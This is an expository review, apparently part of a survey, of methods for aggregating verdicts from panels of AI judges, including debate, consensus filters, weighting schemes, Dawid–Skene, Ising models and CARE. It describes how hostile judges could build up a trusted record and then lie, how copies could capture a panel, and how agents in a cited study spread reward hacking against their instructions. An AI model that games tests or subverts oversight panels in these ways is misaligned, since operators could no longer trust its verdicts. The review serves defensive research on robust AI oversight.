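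Honest disagreement can have the same effect. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated a jury of 12 characters discussing a murder case. Across two models, 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict, and the average number of changed votes was at most six.

### Cheating that spreads by example

A participant may influence others without arguing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

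In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not remove their influence. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. If an operator overrules a hostile judge but leaves its message in the shared history, the message may similarly influence other judges. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading.

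In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. Cheating could therefore spread to agents that had never seen the planted agent's work.

Honest agents can use the same channel. With one cheater in the record and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. These figures are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

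The agents in these experiments were writing code, not judging it. They learned from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly. A judge gains nothing comparable from copying a wrong verdict, so the rates may be lower for judges.

### Filtering messages by the reader's own score

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a way for agents to exchange answers without trusting one another. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, requires the operator to choose a number *F*, the most unreliable neighbours that any agent may have. It then works as follows:

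1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents with which it can communicate.
3. It scores each answer it receives, ignoring any confidence that the sender reports.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
5. It revises its answer using the remaining ones and scores the new version.
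6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

The agents also need enough links that the network does not split into isolated groups when each agent discards *F* messages. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must have a member with *F* + 1 or more links to agents outside its own group. A fully connected network of seven agents meets this condition for *F* = 3, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least four outside links.

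Lee and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every message an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This does not guarantee that the messages are true. A false answer that the reader finds convincing will pass the filter, and an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

The experiments compared this filter with an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. Hostile agents gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. In a fully connected group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one, the strong agents' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81% to 50% with the earlier method and to 78% with the filter. In a harder test, four copies of GPT-5.6-sol faced three hostile agents on competition problems. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with the earlier method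 and to 93% with the filter.

In that last test, the strong agents would have done better not to communicate, since all four were right on every problem at the start. The filter is more useful when some honest agents are weak. In a test with smaller open models, it raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%. With the filter, seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a silent vote. The hostile agents reused answers from a weaker model and did not write anything designed to earn a high score, so the experiments don't show how well the filter works against hostile agents that write persuasive false answers.

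### When discussion improves judging

Discussion may help when one judge notices something the others missed. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that debate is more accurate than an initial majority vote. The proof assumes that at least one judge starts with reasoning that fits the correct interpretation of the task better than any wrong one, and that the judges treat one another's answers as independent evidence and update their beliefs accordingly. It does not cover a hostile judge, whose messages are not evidence of the truth and will mislead judges that treat them as evidence.

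Each experiment used seven copies of one model and up to ten rounds of debate. Debate beat majority voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was only 0.3 percentage points, and most differences were within the margin of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained on all six datasets, by an average of 2.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on one dataset. Debate seems to help capable judges a little and may harm weaker ones, even when all are honest.

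Debate also makes close votes rarer. On JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, the seven copies began with a range of splits, but after two rounds their vote was usually unanimous, whether right or wrong. An operator who sends close verdicts to a person would therefore have few to send, even though many of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

Discussion may help more when judges can check one another's claims. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), several judges looked for errors in long solutions to mathematics problems. Each judge first worked alone and listed every error it found, with the step number and a quotation as evidence. A moderator then led a discussion, or a final judge merged the lists. A jury of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points on a 100-point scale, at 8–16% of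 the cost of Opus. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, which scored 83.9 as a single judge, about ten points more than the best of those three models.

A claim that step 3 is false gives the other judges something to verify, unlike a bare statement that six peers chose "unsafe". But the jury accepts any error that one judge raises and nobody disputes. A hostile judge could exploit this by listing many plausible errors in a good solution, hoping the others would not check them all.

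### Sealed votes

If a panel counts only sealed votes, which judges commit to before seeing anyone else's, a hostile judge can again influence the result only through its own vote. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system designed on this principle. Its evaluators score every answer independently on five criteria, and the system combines the scores with a geometric median. No leader proposes an answer for the others to approve, so an attacker cannot gain control by corrupting the leader. The design still assumes that most evaluators are honest.

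Sealing the votes doesn't make the judges' errors independent. Kohli's nine judges voted separately and still had only about two effective votes. Sealing also doesn't help if the hostile message is in the material the judges assess, because they all read that material before voting.

Several systems combine the two approaches by collecting sealed votes first and allowing discussion afterwards. In *JudgePanel* (2026), three simulated evaluators judge an item separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If they still disagree afterwards, a final judge decides. Discussion therefore can't change a unanimous verdict, but a hostile judge can start a discussion by dissenting and then try to persuade the others.

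An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the sealed votes and comparing them with the later ones. Hu and Qu suggest giving less weight to votes that change sharply after the judges read a shared message, though they did not test this. The sealed votes also help identify the items most at risk. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the first majority was the best easily computed predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure. If the discussion reverses a clear sealed majority, a person can check whether someone raised a valid point or merely persuaded the others.

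## Weighting judges: theorems and tests on data

An operator can give some sealed votes more weight than others. If the operator knows how accurate each judge is, and the judges' errors are independent, a simple formula gives the best weights. But a hostile judge that has earned a large weight can overrule several honest ones. Operators who have no known answers to check the judges against must infer reliability from the pattern of agreement, and the common method can rate judges that copy one another above more accurate independent judges.

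### The best weights for independent judges

Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of error are equally bad. As with the jurors' signals, each "safe" vote from an independent judge that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds that the item is safe by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each judge's vote should have the weight

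$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the panel should choose the verdict with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived this rule in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

A judge that is right half the time gets no weight. In the earlier example of one judge at 90% and two at 60%, the better judge's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 0.81, so the panel always follows the better judge. It is then right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under an equal-weight majority vote.

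Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to questions with *K* possible answers, where a judge's weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). They prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate if the judges are independent given the truth. When all the judges are equally accurate, the rule is the same as majority voting. The rule beats the best single judge unless that judge's weight is at least as large as all the others' together.

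Leaving ties aside, positive weights on a panel of three either let any two judges outvote the third, which is majority voting, or let one judge decide every case. If two judges are each 80% accurate, the third decides every case alone once its accuracy exceeds 94.1%.

### A record earned to be spent

A judge with a 99% record has a weight of 4.60. Five judges at 70% have a combined weight of 4.24, so the panel follows the single judge even when all five disagree with it, and is wrong every time that judge lies. If the judge's record is a fair guide, following it against the other five is correct, but only just, because its verdict is right with probability 59% in that case.

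Operators usually don't assume that a judge with a perfect record is infallible. They might, for instance, add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each judge's count. A judge with *N* right answers out of *N* then has a weight of log(*N* + 1), so a hostile judge needs only 69 right answers and no wrong ones to outvote five judges who are each 70% accurate.

Easy items help a hostile judge earn more weight than the honest judges, but only if the honest judges have been scored on harder items. If all the judges answer the same easy items, they earn similar weights. The danger is greatest when judges can choose which items to assess, or when the hostile judge really is more capable than the rest.

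Records can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models to estimate the probability of events from an online prediction market. Some events had happened before a model's training ended, so its training data might have included the outcome. Large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small, locally run ones across all the questions, but 8.9% better on questions settled after every model's training had ended. An operator who set weights from the older questions could have rewarded some models for remembering answers.

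### Judges that are usually wrong

A judge with accuracy below 50% gets a negative weight. If it is right 10% of the time, its weight is −2.20, so its vote for "safe" counts as much toward "unsafe" as a vote for "unsafe" from a judge that is right 90% of the time. A judge known to be wrong every time would settle each question alone. A saboteur therefore has to keep its record above 50% for its votes to count toward the answers it votes for.

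A single accuracy figure is not enough when judges lean towards one verdict. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the weight for a judge that correctly flags a share *α* of violations and correctly passes a share *β* of acceptable posts:

$$w = \log\frac{\alpha\,\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}$$

It is positive only if *α* + *β* exceeds 1. A judge that never flags anything has *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. Its vote is the same whatever the truth, so it should have no weight.

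On the forum where 5% of posts break the rules, that judge is right 95% of the time. If the operator set weights by overall accuracy, that judge's weight would be 2.94, more than twice the 1.39 of each honest judge. If it sat with four honest judges who are each right 80% of the time, the panel would flag a violation only when all four voted to flag it, which happens 41% of the time. Under simple majority voting, the same panel catches 81.9% of violations.

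### Caps and hidden test items

An operator can limit the damage by capping each judge's weight. The table shows a panel with one judge that is 99% accurate and five that are 70% accurate and have one vote each. The last column gives the panel's accuracy on items where the strong judge knows the answer and votes against it.

| Votes given to the strong judge | It is honest | It lies |
|---|---|---|
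| 1 (ties broken at random) | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 16.8% |
| 5.4 (no cap) | 99.0% | 0% |

Capping a judge's weight at four votes reduces accuracy by almost nothing. If all items mattered equally, the cap would make up for that loss once the judge lied on about one item in 230. A cap of two votes lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points while the judge is honest, but gives the other five judges a better than even chance of stopping a lie. The choice of cap depends on how much worse a targeted error would be than an ordinary one. Capping judges individually does little against an attacker that supplies several, so judges that may share an owner or a base model need a joint cap.

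Hidden test items, whose answers the operator already knows, make lying riskier. If a tenth of the items are tests and the judge can't recognise them, one lie has a 10% chance of landing on a test, and ten lies have a 65% chance of hitting at least one. But a failed test looks like an honest mistake. One failure in 100 tests reduces a perfect judge's weight from 4.62 to 3.91. Five judges who are each 70% accurate could then outvote it, but four still could not.

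The tests also have to resemble the items on which a judge would gain by lying. A judge that favors its own developer's model can answer every first-aid question correctly and still favor that model elsewhere. To catch it, the operator needs tests in which that developer's model gave the worse answer.

### The weighted-majority algorithm

Log-odds weights are best only if the judges are independent and their accuracy stays the same. The weighted-majority algorithm, which the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed, assumes neither. For questions with two possible answers, it works as follows:

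1. Give every judge a weight of 1.
2. Choose the answer with the larger total weight.
3. When the true answer is known, halve the weight of every judge that was wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new item.

Let *N* be the number of judges, *m* the number of mistakes the best judge makes and *M* the number the panel makes. Whenever the panel is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer. Halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. After *M* mistakes the total is therefore at most *N*(3/4)<sup>*M*</sup>, while the best judge alone still has a weight of (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>. Since one judge's weight cannot exceed the total,

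$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N)$$

This holds whatever the other judges do, even if they lie, collude or see the weights. The operator does not need to know in advance which judge is best.

The guarantee is useful only if some judge is very good. On RewardBench, the best of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on 45 of 1,000 items, so the algorithm would make at most 116 mistakes, while a plain majority vote of the nine made 73. If the best judge had been wrong on 200 items, the limit would be 489, hardly better than tossing a coin. The algorithm can instead follow one judge picked at random on each item, with probability proportional to its weight. This lowers the factor from 2.41 to about 1.39 for the expected number of mistakes, provided hostile judges can't predict the choice.

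A limit on the number of mistakes also does not restrict which items they fall on. Suppose a hostile judge has been right every time while eight honest judges have each made 20 mistakes. The eight now have a combined weight of 1/131,072 (2<sup>−17</sup>), and the hostile judge has a weight of 1. Each lie halves the hostile judge's weight, so it can impose 17 wrong verdicts in a row before losing control, even if the other eight are right each time. All 17 are within the guarantee. If the operator never let a judge's weight fall below a tenth of the largest, the eight would have 0.8 between them and could stop the second lie. Such a floor changes the guarantee, because the proof relies on every wrong judge losing half its weight.

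The algorithm also needs the true answer after each item. Forecasting questions eventually provide one, since the event either happens or doesn't. But most panels exist because nobody knows the answers. An operator who checks only a sample of items gets a guarantee only for that sample.

### Dawid–Skene: reliability from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reliability without known answers. It alternates between guessing the answers and rating the judges:

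1. On each item, take the share of votes for each label as the probability that the label is right.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were known, and estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If the judges are independent given the truth, one that often agrees with the others probably agrees because it is often right. This doesn't hold for copies, which agree with each other even when they are wrong. Suppose two judges on a panel of five are copies of one model, always vote alike and are right 70% of the time. The other three err independently and are right 75% of the time. A majority vote is then right on 81.6% of the items.

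When the two labels are equally common, the method first estimates 76% accuracy for each copy and 69% for each of the other judges. The next round gives 87% and 68%. The copies' higher rating makes their answers seem more probable, which raises their rating again. Eventually the method rates the copies as almost perfect and the better judges at 60%, which is how often they agree with the copies. The panel then follows the copies on every item and is right only 70% of the time.

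An attacker with two identical judges could therefore control a panel of five. Under majority voting, it would also need at least one other judge to err. If three of the five judges are copies, majority voting fails too, and Dawid–Skene makes the better judges hard to find. If the two independent judges are right 95% of the time, Dawid–Skene would estimate their accuracy at 68%.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on real data, using panels of 11 to 20 small models on six datasets of labels or preferences. The method beat majority voting on three datasets, by up to 10.5 percentage points, and lost on the other three. On two of the datasets where it lost, both based on comparisons of AI responses, its accuracy was about 55%, compared with 70% for the majority.

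*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority voting for a panel of 11 models, partly because earlier studies had found it better than Dawid–Skene for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. But Zhao and colleagues' mixed results suggest that panel size is a poor guide to which rule will do better.

### Ising models: counting pairs as well as votes

A vote total can miss information about who agrees with whom. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe three judges on their conference poster, two of whom usually agree when the correct label is 0 and usually disagree when it is 1. If those two both vote 1 and the third votes 0, the majority vote is 1. But the two judges' agreement is evidence for 0, and it can be stronger evidence than their votes.

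To use such patterns, Balasubramanian and colleagues borrow the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be judge *i*'s vote, either 0 or 1. The log-odds in favour of label 1 are

$$\sum_i w_i v_i + \sum_{i<k} u_{ik}\, v_i v_k + c$$

Each *w<sub>i</sub>* is judge *i*'s weight, and each *u<sub>ik</sub>* is an adjustment that applies when judges *i* and *k* both vote 1. The constant *c* includes a term for how common label 1 is. The panel chooses label 1 if the total is at least zero. If judges are linked in the same way for both labels, the pair adjustments cancel, leaving a weighted vote whose weights account for the links.

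One of their numerical examples has three judges whose votes are 0, 1 and 1. This combination occurs on 0.48% of items whose label is 0 and on 0.019% of those whose label is 1, so if the labels are equally common, an item with these votes has a 3.8% chance of having label 1. A rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives 96.8%.

The judges in this example are unusual because two of them are usually wrong and nearly always agree with each other. A simple majority would therefore be right on only 16% of items. Weights calculated as if the judges were independent reverse those two judges' votes and raise accuracy to 83.8%. The links between the judges are the same for both labels, so the best rule is still a weighted vote, and adjusting the weights for the links raises accuracy to 86.2%. Most of the improvement over a simple majority comes from the negative weights.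 The confident reversal does occur, but only for a combination of votes that appears on one item in 400.

Two theorems in the paper describe larger differences. In one, every judge votes 1 half the time whatever the label is, so a single vote carries no information. But the judges tend to vote alike when the label is 1 and split when it is 0. A rule that assumes independence can only guess the more common label, while a rule that uses the size of the majority becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

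The other theorem covers judges that are each better than chance. For instance, suppose about 80% of a very large panel votes correctly on every item with label 0. On 85% of the items with label 1, 93% of the judges vote correctly, but on the remaining 15%, 93% vote for 0. Each judge is still right about 80% of the time on both labels. A rule that assumes independence gets that 15% wrong however many judges there are. A better rule would choose label 1 when 93% vote for 0, because only about 80% do so when the label really is 0.

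Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with ten models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. The method learned from the votes alone, alternating as Dawid–Skene does, and the researchers used the correct labels only to measure accuracy.

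| Task | Majority | Weights, assuming independence | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, separate links for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising version gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the weighted vote. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports this as a 9–14% improvement relative to the weighted vote's accuracy. The main results don't include the best single judge, so they don't show whether the panel did better than that judge alone.

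The summary task suggests that some of the gains come from correcting a lean the judges share. About half the summaries were accurate, so a majority vote of ten strong models did only slightly better than random guessing. The judges probably leaned strongly towards one label. Learning each judge's two error rates corrected much of this lean and added 17.6 points, more than twice what allowing for the links between judges then added. An earlier version of the experiment used six of the ten judges. With the other four added, majority voting's accuracy on summaries fell from 60% to 56%, while that of the better Ising version rose from 68% to 81%.

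The method has many numbers to learn. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and each pair has a separate link for each label, which makes 90 links. On the smallest dataset, with 1,100 summaries, the simpler version did slightly better.

The estimated links were usually stronger between models from the same company than across companies. On the summary task, however, the link between the two DeepSeek models (0.098) was weaker than the average link between judges from different companies (0.111). As in Kohli's data, company names did not reliably predict which judges would err together.

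### CARE: hidden common causes

Zhao and colleagues start from one cause of correlation between judges: several may respond to something other than quality, such as length. Suppose judge 1's score is an answer's quality plus a bonus for length, and judge 2's score is the same quality plus twice that bonus. Both judges overrate long answers, and averaging their scores doesn't remove the bonus. But twice judge 1's score minus judge 2's score is exactly the quality. The scores of correlated judges can therefore contain more information than their average, and an honest judge may deserve a negative weight.

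CARE, which Zhao and colleagues first presented in 2025 as *From Many Voices to One*, tries to find such combinations without known answers. It inverts the table of how the judges' scores vary together, which separates direct links between judges from indirect ones. It then splits the result into a part with only a few links between particular pairs of judges and a part that a few hidden factors can explain. One factor should be quality and the others shared biases. CARE weights each judge according to how strongly it responds to the quality factor. A second version, for labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses correlations across all three.

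By default, CARE treats the strongest common factor as quality. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, it will measure length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this is a risk. Hostile judges could exploit the same assumption if there were enough of them to create the strongest common factor.

CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores. Its largest reduction in error, 26.8% on UltraFeedback, is relative to taking the most common score, an odd rule for a numerical scale. The reduction relative to a plain average was about 9% on that dataset. On the six datasets of labels and preferences, the three-group version beat majority voting every time, by 3 to 21 points, while the other version did worse than majority voting on three of the six.

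Zhao and colleagues also tested worthless answers, some of them just a punctuation mark or a phrase such as "Thought process:", which judges sometimes accept as correct. Majority voting accepted 44–67% of them, depending on the text. CARE accepted none for two of the six texts and 37–50% for the other four. CARE is therefore useful against an attacker who exploits a weakness that many judges share, but a single judge that misreports creates no common factor for it to find.

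### Whether Kohli's result conflicts with these

Kohli tried three alternatives to majority voting on his nine-judge panel: Dawid–Skene, weighting each judge by its accuracy, and choosing weights to reduce the effect of shared errors. He set the weights for the second and third using correct labels, always from items he did not test on.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
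| Majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights gained at most 0.8 points, on AlphaNLI, which closed 10.5% of the gap to a simulated panel of independent judges. The correlation-based weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the votes rather than the rule for combining them.

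A simpler explanation for the result with accuracy weights is that the nine judges were about equally accurate, ranging only from 64.4% to 71.8% on MNLI. With such similar weights, any five judges outweigh any four, so weighting could change the verdict only when labels tied for first place, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items. Even log-odds weights would not have let four of these judges outvote five. The result shows that weighting does almost nothing when judges are about equally good, whether or not their errors are correlated.

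The studies also use different judges and measure progress differently. Kohli reports how much of the distance to a hypothetical independent panel each rule covers, while Balasubramanian and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report gains over simple rules. A method can gain several points and still be far from an independent panel. CARE used small models as judges, and majority voting on its label and preference tasks was right only 52–70% of the time, which left more bias to correct than Kohli's panel had on RewardBench.

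Kohli did not test the Ising method or CARE, but he argues that CARE would face the same limit because no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about two. This argument goes further than his evidence, because the effective number of votes describes the precision of an equally weighted average. The example of the two judges that favour length shows that another combination can recover information that the average loses.

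The 29 MNLI items on which all nine judges chose the same wrong label set a firmer limit. A rule that uses only votes must treat them like the many items on which the same unanimous vote was right, so it can't correct them without making more verdicts wrong than it corrects. But the majority was wrong on 280 items in all, and nobody knows how many of the other 251 a better rule could correct. Running the Ising method and CARE on Kohli's votes would help answer this.

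In Douven's forecasting study, learned weights did beat every judge. He fitted them to 160 questions with known outcomes and tested them on 94 later ones. Both a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the models' estimates, had lower average squared errors than any of the 15 models and than the models' mean or median. The two methods did about equally well, so the gain seems to come from the weights and not from the network's added complexity. Weighting could help more here than on Kohli's panel because Douven's models differed widely in strength and gave probabilities instead of bare votes.

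### Surprisingly popular answers

All these weights depend on a judge's record over many items. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can find an informed minority on a single question. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose ten participants say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Seven say yes, because it is the state's best-known city, and expect 90% to agree. Three say no, because they know the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 70% to say yes because the mistake is common. On average, the participants expect 84% to say yes and 16% to say no. "No" wins because its actual share, 30%, is higher than predicted. This method doesn't require anyone to know that they are uninformed, unlike the game-theoretic models in which uninformed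 voters abstain.

A hostile participant can also cheat through its prediction. If one of the three informed participants falsely answers yes but still predicts 70%, "yes" gets 80% of the answers against an average prediction of 84%, so "no" still wins. If it also predicts that nobody will say yes, the average prediction drops to 77% and "yes" wins.

The rule can fail even when nearly every judge is right. If nine honest judges give the correct answer and each expects 92% agreement, a single dissenter reduces the actual share to 90%. The dissenter's answer is then surprisingly popular and wins, provided the dissenter's own prediction of the correct answer's share is not far below the others'. A majority vote would still select the correct answer.

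Ai and colleagues calculate the predictions from past votes instead of asking judges for them, which removes the false predictions. If judge 1 answers "A", for example, they predict judge 2's answer from how often judge 2 has answered "A" when judge 1 did. They prove that, for AI models in their setting, the rule gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. They suggest that language models have weaker systematic biases than people, so the rule has less to correct.

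Their set-up may explain more of the result, because they shuffle the labels at random so that no label is more popular overall. With two labels, and every pair of judges agreeing equally often, the surprisingly popular answer is then always the majority's answer. The informed minority in the Pennsylvania example won because its members expected to be outnumbered, and calculations from shuffled past votes don't include that expectation. To use such expectations, a panel has to ask its judges to predict each other's votes and accept that some may lie.
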